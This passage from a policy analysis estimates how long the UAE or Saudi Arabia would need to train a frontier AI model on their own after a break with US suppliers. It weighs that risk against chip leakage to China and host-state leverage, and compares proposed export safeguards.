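This result could change if the laboratory needs many experiments. Transformer quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, as saying on a podcast that such experiments are essential before a company commits to a long and costly run. Spending figures that Denain and Wu collected suggest how much compute this takes. MiniMax spent about 3.4 times as much on all its other research computing as on its final training runs, and OpenAI spent about 9.4 times as much.

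If a Gulf laboratory needed the same ratio of experiment compute to final-run compute as MiniMax, 35,000 chips would take about 13 months to do the experiments for a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which just fits within the 14 months in the upper estimate for the team. At OpenAI's ratio, the experiments would take almost three years, and a shortage of chips would delay the project more than a shortage of people. A cluster of 100,000 chips would finish the same experiments in about a year, so a larger cluster would help more with the experiments than with the final run.

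MBZUAI would probably need fewer experiments than OpenAI, but more than MiniMax if it could no longer train on other developers' models.

All four ranges also assume that the laboratory succeeds. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, only five companies have been able to spend the billions of dollars that a cutting-edge model now costs, and three of them have had little success. Meta and xAI, two of the companies it criticizes, have far more chips than either Gulf state controls.

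### The moving target

A Gulf laboratory that takes 26 months to match Claude Fable 5.2, today's best model, will finish 26 months behind the frontier. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. At that rate, the record would be about 204 by then, while the Gulf model would score 174. For comparison, Fable 5.2 scores eight points higher than Fable 5.1, which scored 166 in October according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

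A state may therefore want to match the best model that exists when it finishes. Whether it can do this with a fixed number of chips depends on a race between a straight line and a compounding curve. Let F be the compute that a frontier model needs today, and suppose it grows fivefold a year. If the state's chips can perform K operations a year, then after t years of training they have performed K × t, while the frontier has moved to F × 5^t. The state catches up only if, for some t:

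K × t ≥ F × 5^t

Training for longer narrows the gap with the frontier at first, but eventually the frontier advances faster than the chips can add compute. The gap is smallest at t = 1/ln 5, which is 0.62 years or about seven and a half months. Epoch AI used a different method, weighing the benefit of a longer run against the drawbacks of delay, and found that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile.

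At the best moment, the condition becomes K ≥ 4.4 × F. With F at 3 × 10^26, the state needs chips that can perform 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP a year, or about 48,000 GB300s at 35 percent of peak speed. G42's 35,000 chips already fall short, and the number needed grows fivefold a year, to about 240,000 in December 2027 and 1.2 million in December 2028.

The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE would pass the test only for a run that started by about the end of May 2027. If the full gigawatt, roughly 420,000 GB300s, opened in January 2028 as Epoch AI projects, it would pass for runs that started by about April 2028. Post-training would take months more, while frontier models kept improving.

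In all three UAE cases and in the Saudi case, the state could reach the fixed target but not the moving one. After a departure in December 2026, the UAE would need at least 12 months to prepare its team, but the 100,000 chips would be too few in less than six months. Only the 1 GW cluster leaves enough time, and only if a team able to use it is ready by early 2028. The UAE would have to build that team during the partnership, because hiring after the break would start too late.

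The dates are less certain than the pattern. If a frontier model needs 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP today instead of 3 × 10^26, every deadline moves eight or nine months later or earlier. The growth rate matters more. With threefold growth a year, the 200 MW cluster would be large enough until about the end of 2027.

Growth in training compute may well slow. *Sovereign by necessity?* identifies power, capital and data as the limits that are replacing chip supply, and *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that growth will be three to four times slower after 2027 to 2029. For now, though, Nesov guesses that a larger Anthropic model, whose pre-training the company has delayed until January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, five times the guess for Fable 5.0.

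A large purchase of chips would not keep a state close to the leading laboratories for long, because the laboratories' own computing power is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Anthropic could use 209,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, somewhat fewer than the first stage of Stargate UAE would hold. A year later Anthropic had about 1.19 million and OpenAI had 1.74 million, and OpenAI devoted roughly half of its compute to research. A Gulf state that lost its suppliers could not keep up with this growth, and even with suppliers, a gigawatt data center takes about two years to build.

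Starting from published weights would take much less time, because the state could skip pre-training and most of the experiments that lead up to it. But a state that adapts another developer's model gains that model's abilities without showing that it can train one independently.

### Published estimates of similar intervals

*Sovereign by necessity?* comes closest to a general estimate. It concludes that "a determined state can always build last year's model", which by definition lags behind the systems its adversaries may have. That lag of about a year is close to the 11 months at the low end of the UAE's range after a sales stop. But the paper describes how far behind the frontier a state would be, not how long it would take to go from a decision to a finished model. Its argument rests on falling costs, which help a state only if it can still buy what it needs and already has people who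 can train models.

*Agreements Have a Clock* simulates catch-up times of 4.4 and 12 months, which are shorter than most of the estimates above because the follower already knows how to train frontier models and the leader makes no progress while paused.

Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model in October 2026 scored about the same on cybersecurity as the best closed models from six or seven months earlier. This gap covers only one field, and it leaves out the time needed to assemble a team, because the laboratories behind such models have been training them for years.

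At the CNAS rate, the cost of a given ability falls a thousandfold in five years, or tenfold every 20 months. A laboratory with a tenth of the leader's budget could then train an equally capable model 20 months after the leader. If chips did not get cheaper and better methods alone cut the cost by a factor of 2.7 a year, the wait would be about 28 months. At a factor of 1.5 a year, it would be more than five and a half years.

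## Whether Gulf compute latency is a risk

The case against placing large numbers of advanced chips in the Gulf requires four claims to be true: the chips will be there in large numbers, the host state could gain control of them, it could then train a frontier model or let somebody else train one, and the result would harm American or global security. The leading advocates of this argument are current and former researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, though their work also provides some of the best evidence against it.

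### Whether the chips will be there

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (*Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East*, 2025) urged Washington to hold back in May 2025, when it was considering sales of hundreds of thousands or even millions of chips. The agreement with the UAE then allowed 500,000 chips a year. A fifth would reportedly go to G42 and the rest to US companies, according to a CNAS study (Egan, *Global Compute and National Security*, 2025). If the UAE used the whole quota for GB300s, one year's imports would have the computing power of about 1.25 million H100s, a little less than Colossus 2.

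The Carnegie researchers Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) have since questioned, in *The Compute Coalition*, whether the Gulf can build on the scale the world needs. They point out that all the Gulf countries together generated just over 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, less than a fifth of the American total. But a state needs far less for one training run. The whole 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, running all year, would use about 44 terawatt-hours.

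War is the more serious obstacle. The same paper models the lifetime value of a 100 MW data center in ten countries. Without a war, the UAE ranks first because projects there take about 22 months from approval to first operation, compared with 24 in the United States. With a six-month delay, more expensive construction and war insurance, the UAE falls 1.7 percent behind the United States. With a year's delay and higher costs, it falls to sixth place, 7.8 percent behind.

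A gap of that size would send some private projects elsewhere but would not deter a government that wants the chips for reasons other than profit. The claim will therefore probably be true of the UAE by 2028. It was not yet true in November 2026, when neither country had a large cluster confirmed to be running.

### Whether the host could gain control

Konstantin Pilz, then at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US policy group, told Transformer in late 2024 that the more compute is located abroad, the less the US government can do to make sure people use it responsibly. Egan asks what would happen if the UAE acquired enough compute to overtake the United States and no longer needed American partners.

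Phillips-Robins and his colleagues concede that a host country does not automatically control the models that foreign companies train there. A data center that Microsoft builds in Kenya remains largely a foreign operation, and the models in it fall behind unless their developer keeps updating them. The Gulf arrangements are similar, since the UAE can probably direct only 10 to 20 percent of the advanced chips on its territory.

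However, a state can gain control without breaking with the cloud companies. According to *The Compute Coalition*, a host government can require them to work with local partners and keep data in the country, and can encourage them to share their knowledge. Companies that have already spent billions on a site cannot easily refuse.

Saudi Arabia took over its oil industry gradually. It bought 25 percent of Aramco from the company's American owners in 1973, raised its share to 60 percent in 1974 and owned all of it by 1980. American staff stayed and trained Saudi engineers, and Aramco got its first Saudi president in 1984. A gradual transfer at Stargate UAE would likewise leave the state with a working cluster and people who know how to run it, whereas a sudden break would drive those people away.

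The transfer of Aramco to Saudi ownership took more than a decade, but an AI chip is outdated in about four years. The UAE would need lasting control over the supply of new chips, and Washington controls that supply. G42 has also reportedly discussed selling a majority stake to Americans, which would shift control away from the UAE.

### Whether anyone could train a frontier model there

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wrote that the Gulf states want the chips in order to develop and run world-leading models. The obstacle is their lack of skill. If chip sales stopped, the UAE would need roughly 11 to 26 months to match the best model of December 2026, and Saudi Arabia would need two to four years. By then, the leading developers would have better models.

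That delay could matter less if the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling. Egan cites an estimate that it halves every eight months. At that rate, a run that needs 3 × 10^26 FLOP today would need about 3 × 10^25 in 26 months, which 35,000 GB300s could perform in 12 days. A slow team would then have time for several failed attempts.

The Gulf states fall further behind the frontier only while the leading laboratories keep training larger models. If American and Chinese developers paused under an agreement that the UAE had not joined, the UAE might catch up in a year or two. This is the best reason to worry about independent training in particular, but no such pause is in force.

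The claim is much stronger if it includes letting others use the chips. Pilz told Transformer that Gulf states could give Chinese companies cloud access, or "even just train AI models and send them to China". Chinese laboratories have experienced teams but too few chips, so this would skip the stage that takes a Gulf state longest. By the same arithmetic, pre-training a model the size of DeepSeek's V4-Pro would take 35,000 GB300s about four days.

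### Whether the result would do harm

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy expect powerful models to strengthen the two states' surveillance and hacking, and they warn of damage to Israel's military advantage, which Washington has long promised to preserve. In *If Compute is the New Oil*, Mona Yacoubian and Sam Zabin of the Center for Strategic and International Studies describe two surveillance systems already in use, Falcon Eye in Abu Dhabi and Oyoon in Dubai. Both analyze video from thousands of cameras to recognize faces and interpret behavior. *The Compute Coalition* also warns of accidents, because governments that suppress dissent are more likely to hide failures.

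A state can cause most of these harms without training its own frontier model. Falcon Eye and Oyoon are already running, and a police force or hacking unit can download a strong Chinese model. In October 2026 the best of these models trailed the best closed models in cybersecurity by only six or seven months, so a Gulf model that arrived two years late would add little.

A state that controlled a large cluster would gain more from running downloaded models than from training its own. Running a model on millions of camera feeds or hacking targets takes a great deal of compute, and the state could start within weeks. The ability to train its own model would become more important if Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights.

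### The case for the partnerships

Trump administration officials present the agreements as a way to spread American technology on American terms. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said the country has "a duty to promote American technological leadership" as well as protecting its lead. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the UAE agreement contained strong guarantees against diversion of US technology. *AI, the Gulf, and the US*, a Middle East Institute primer (Egan and Soliman 2026), gives a fuller version of the argument, which has three parts.

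One argument against the risk is that dependence on American chips and firms restrains the host state. Soliman calls the relationship "compute-for-alignment" because the Gulf states accept American technical standards and safeguards in return for access. Egan thinks the UAE may resist strict conditions but probably has no better option while nobody else can supply such chips. The restraint should last, because a state that wants to stay near the frontier needs new chips every year.

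American pressure restrains the Gulf states only where Washington checks what they do. G42 gave up its Chinese investments under that pressure, but Egan notes that these reportedly moved to another fund that Sheikh Tahnoon also controls. The July 2026 rule let G42 import chips without a license for nine months, so Washington lost a regular occasion to check.

The argument from dependence assumes that Washington would cut off a partner that broke the rules, but some members of Congress doubt that this administration would use its leverage. MGX had paid for a $2 billion stake in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with a digital currency from World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with the Trump family. According to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the July rule and called for Lutnick to testify about its security risks. Representative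 Sydney Kamlager-Dove said "it smells like it could be an illegal pay-to-play scheme", as The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* reported. The White House denied any conflict of interest.

The second argument for selling chips to the Gulf is that refusing would push it toward China. Yacoubian and Zabin call China a viable alternative for both states because it does not tightly control chip exports and leads in open models. Soliman writes that the Gulf could reach its goals with China instead of the United States, though this would take longer and be more complex. Egan is more worried about Saudi Arabia than about the UAE. Saudi Arabia has never claimed to have cut its technology ties with China, and trade between the two countries grew from $67 billion in 2020 to $107 billion in 2023.

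Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy reply that China cannot make a comparable offer because it does not make enough advanced chips for itself. *The Compute Coalition* estimates China's output of AI chips in 2026 at only 1 to 2 percent of America's. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy are right about the next few years. The threat of the Gulf states turning to China is a good argument against refusing all sales, but a weak one against attaching conditions. That argument will become stronger as Chinese factories improve, and China can already supply models, cloud services and customers.

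Third, the United States gains electricity and money. Soliman describes the Gulf as an outside accelerator for American AI, with surplus energy that lets it turn chips into working data centers quickly. In return for the July rule, the UAE also promised to match its AI investments at home with investments in American AI infrastructure.

The gain in energy looks modest. In the Carnegie model, the UAE's advantage over the United States is only 3.5 percent of a data center's value, before counting any cost of war. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argue that Australia, Canada, Finland and Norway could supply energy more safely, and that chips sold to Gulf companies are unavailable to American ones. The capital is worth more, but Gulf funds could invest it in American laboratories without any chips going to the Gulf, though Washington chose to link the investment to the chips.

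### Whether mutual dependence prevents a break

Advocates of the partnerships often add that both sides now have too much to lose. The UAE's stake is easy to document. The UAE's MGX joined xAI's $20 billion funding round in January 2026, co-led Anthropic's $30 billion round in February and OpenAI's $122 billion round in March, and took part in Anthropic's $65 billion round in May, according to Ya Libnan's *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026).

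Anthropic's shares began trading in November, and an MGX spokesperson put the fund's unrealized gain on them at about $20 billion (Varghese 2026, *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*). That is more than two and a half times the estimated cost of the first stage of Stargate UAE, so a freeze on this one holding would cost the UAE more than it could gain by seizing the site.

These stakes give the UAE much less power over the laboratories. A $5 billion investment in a company valued at $1.25 trillion buys 0.4 percent of it. OpenAI is the more exposed of the two large laboratories. It had planned to raise up to $30 billion in September at a valuation of up to $1.5 trillion, then cut the target by at least a third. *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方*, published by the Chinese outlet TMTPost, reported that a group of Emirati investors including MGX was expected to be the largest backer of the smaller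 round. OpenAI would miss that money, but other investors could probably replace it.

*OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes four agreements that OpenAI signed in Abu Dhabi on November 2, 2026. In one, OpenAI's models help officials check applications against government rules, starting with food imports. Mubadala will use the models to analyze investments. Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, will spend five years bringing the models to Emirati businesses, schools and government offices.

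A break would disrupt more of Emirati life as these services spread. The damage would be small now, because officials still make the final decisions and could go back to checking permits by hand. Growing reliance also gives the government a reason to want a domestic substitute, so the agreements may make a break less likely but also encourage the government to prepare for one.

Defense is the UAE's strongest tie to the United States, as this year's Iranian attacks showed. The UAE's longest-range missile defenses are American Patriot and THAAD systems, which need American interceptors, although it has also bought South Korean systems. It would be reckless for the UAE to seize American servers while relying on the United States for protection from missile attacks.

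The UAE supported the American campaign against Iran, and the Commerce Department cited that support when it eased the chip rules in July. The Jerusalem Post, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Emirati officials went directly to the White House soon after the campaign began. They pointed to India, which gained better trade terms after becoming a major defense partner.

History gives reason for caution. Saudi Arabia depended on American weapons in 1973 and still joined a five-month oil embargo against the United States. Russia invaded Ukraine even though Western governments could freeze much of its reserves. The United States has also broken off part of its relationship with the Gulf before, when the Biden administration stopped chip exports there in late 2023 over the two states' links to China. It later let only some through.

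Because the United States and the Gulf states depend on each other, some breaks between them are much less likely than others. There is perhaps a 2 percent chance that the UAE will seize American servers in the next three years. The United States is far more likely, at perhaps 30 percent, to again halt or sharply cut chip sales to the UAE or Saudi Arabia, because it has done so before and doing so would do it little harm. Saudi Arabia is the more likely target, since it needs a license for each purchase and has closer trade ties with China.

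### Independent training, leakage and leverage

Much of the public argument about Gulf chips concerns two dangers that have little to do with a Gulf state training its own model. One is leakage, in which chips, rented computing or stolen model weights reach China. The other is leverage, in which a host state pressures American companies by threatening the data centers they depend on.

| Worry | Who would have to act | Needs a rupture? | How soon |
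|---|---|---|---|
| Independent training | The host state, with a team it has yet to complete | Usually | One to five years after the decision |
| Leakage to China | A smuggler, a cloud seller or a thief | No | Now |
| Leverage over US firms | The host government | No, a threat is enough | From about 2028, as the large sites open |

Leakage is the most pressing risk. It requires no new skills in the Gulf, and Chinese laboratories could use the compute immediately. Egan reports that smuggling has already brought advanced chips to China. No diversion of the chips licensed to G42 or Humain in 2025 appears to have become public, but the first deliveries were only about a year ago.

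Rented computing is harder to stop than smuggling because no chips cross a border. A data center may still rent up to about 750 H100-equivalents to Chinese companies without a license. Even that many, running at 35 percent of peak speed, could repeat the pre-training of DeepSeek's V4-Flash in under four months, and several data centers could each rent out that much.

Model weights could also be stolen from Gulf data centers. Yusuf Mahmood, then a research fellow at the think tank RAND, told Transformer that companies would find it "significantly harder" to secure weights abroad. Pilz added that American intelligence agencies have less ability to investigate or prevent theft there. OpenAI has since begun serving Abu Dhabi's government from chips inside the UAE, and the weights are presumably on those machines. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told The Wall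 Street Journal that the UAE's help against Iran does not show it can keep a data center secure.

The Gulf's leverage will grow with its share of the world's AI computing. *The Compute Coalition* compares this leverage to the power of oil exporters, and suggests that even a single-digit share of world supply could do real harm if the host could credibly take it offline. Soliman puts the AI capacity that Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar plan at 8 to 10 GW. The Carnegie paper cites a forecast of more than 100 GW worldwide by 2030, so the Gulf would have up to about a tenth if it built all its planned capacity by then.

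Soliman replies that companies can move computing work to other sites, which they could never do with an oil field. They can do this when a single building is damaged, but moving several gigawatts of work would be harder, because the leading laboratories are short of compute and would have to drop other work to make room. Amazon's slow recovery from the Iranian strikes also suggests that moving work is difficult.

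Independent training is the least pressing of the three. It takes the longest, would probably produce a model behind the frontier, and usually follows a break that would badly hurt the host. It deserves attention now mainly because the necessary skill builds up slowly and quietly during the partnership.

### What each safeguard would prevent

Most of the proposed safeguards address only one of these dangers, and several leave the host's ability to train a model untouched.

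| Safeguard | What it would prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cap the chips that Emirati companies receive | Independent training at the frontier | Limits the model's rank, not its absolute ability |
| Keep the largest clusters in the US and close allies | Independent training and leverage | Companies lose a fast place to build |
| Spread data centers over more democracies | Leverage | Most of them build more slowly than the UAE |
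| Check who rents chips and where the chips are | Leakage | Relies on the operator's honesty |
| Encrypt model weights and keep the keys abroad | Theft, and use of the models after a seizure | Leaves the chips usable |
| Make G42 a US company | The host taking over G42's chips | The site and its electricity stay Emirati |
| Offer good American AI services | The wish to train alone | Deepens dependence on one supplier |

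In 2025, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy proposed a cap under which American companies could build some data centers with local partners but would keep their largest operations out of the Gulf. Emirati companies would get only enough chips to train models "a generation behind the state of the art". The 35,000 GB300s that Washington licensed to G42 six months later already exceed that limit on paper, since running them for three months may supply enough compute to train a model as strong as today's best.

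A cap of this kind addresses worries about relative power because it keeps the Gulf behind the leaders. It does less to prevent dangers that depend on a model's absolute capability, such as the ability to help attack a power grid, because as training methods improve, the permitted chips will eventually be enough to train such a model.

Under Egan's plan, the United States and its closest allies would keep the largest clusters. Partners elsewhere would get smaller ones along with useful AI services, so that they have less reason to want a frontier cluster of their own. OpenAI's November agreements are close to what she proposed for services. However, the 1 GW Stargate UAE cluster does not fit her plan, because in early 2028 it may be two-fifths the size of the largest site in the world.

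Building data centers in more countries would reduce the Gulf's leverage without taking anything from it. *The Compute Coalition* recommends faster permits and grid connections in allied democracies, where projects take about 42 months in Germany and 34 in Britain. Saving a year would be worth about $550 million to a typical 100 MW data center in the United States, so governments could attract projects without subsidies. Phillips-Robins and his colleagues still recommend that Washington work with the Gulf.

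To prevent leakage, Egan recommends that Gulf operators verify their cloud customers' identities, meet strict cybersecurity and physical security standards, and show that no chips go to China. Transformer described an earlier version of this arrangement, a Commerce Department program that gave approved foreign data centers easier access to chips once they met security standards. Location checks would help show where chips are, but not who is using them. In mid-November 2026, members of Congress were pressing for new bills on sensitive technology sales, also aimed at China, according to Hindustan Times' *US lawmakers push tougher AI chip export curbs on China* (2026).

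The best opportunity to impose such checks comes in April 2027, when G42's license-free status expires. Washington could make renewal depend on customer records that American auditors can inspect at short notice. This would reduce the most pressing danger more than a change in G42's ownership, which would transfer legal title to the chips without showing who rents them.

None of these proposals limits access to an experienced team, which a Gulf state would need most to train a frontier model alone. Washington could try to limit that access with a rule for frontier training modeled on its 2022 limits on Americans' work for Chinese chip factories. The rule would affect MBZUAI's California staff first. It would also treat a partner like an adversary, and the UAE would probably respond by recruiting elsewhere.

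A milder option is to let American operators staff the largest Gulf clusters and to track how many local engineers learn to run them. But that conflicts with the partnership's terms, because knowledge is one of the main things the Gulf states expect in return for their land, power and money.
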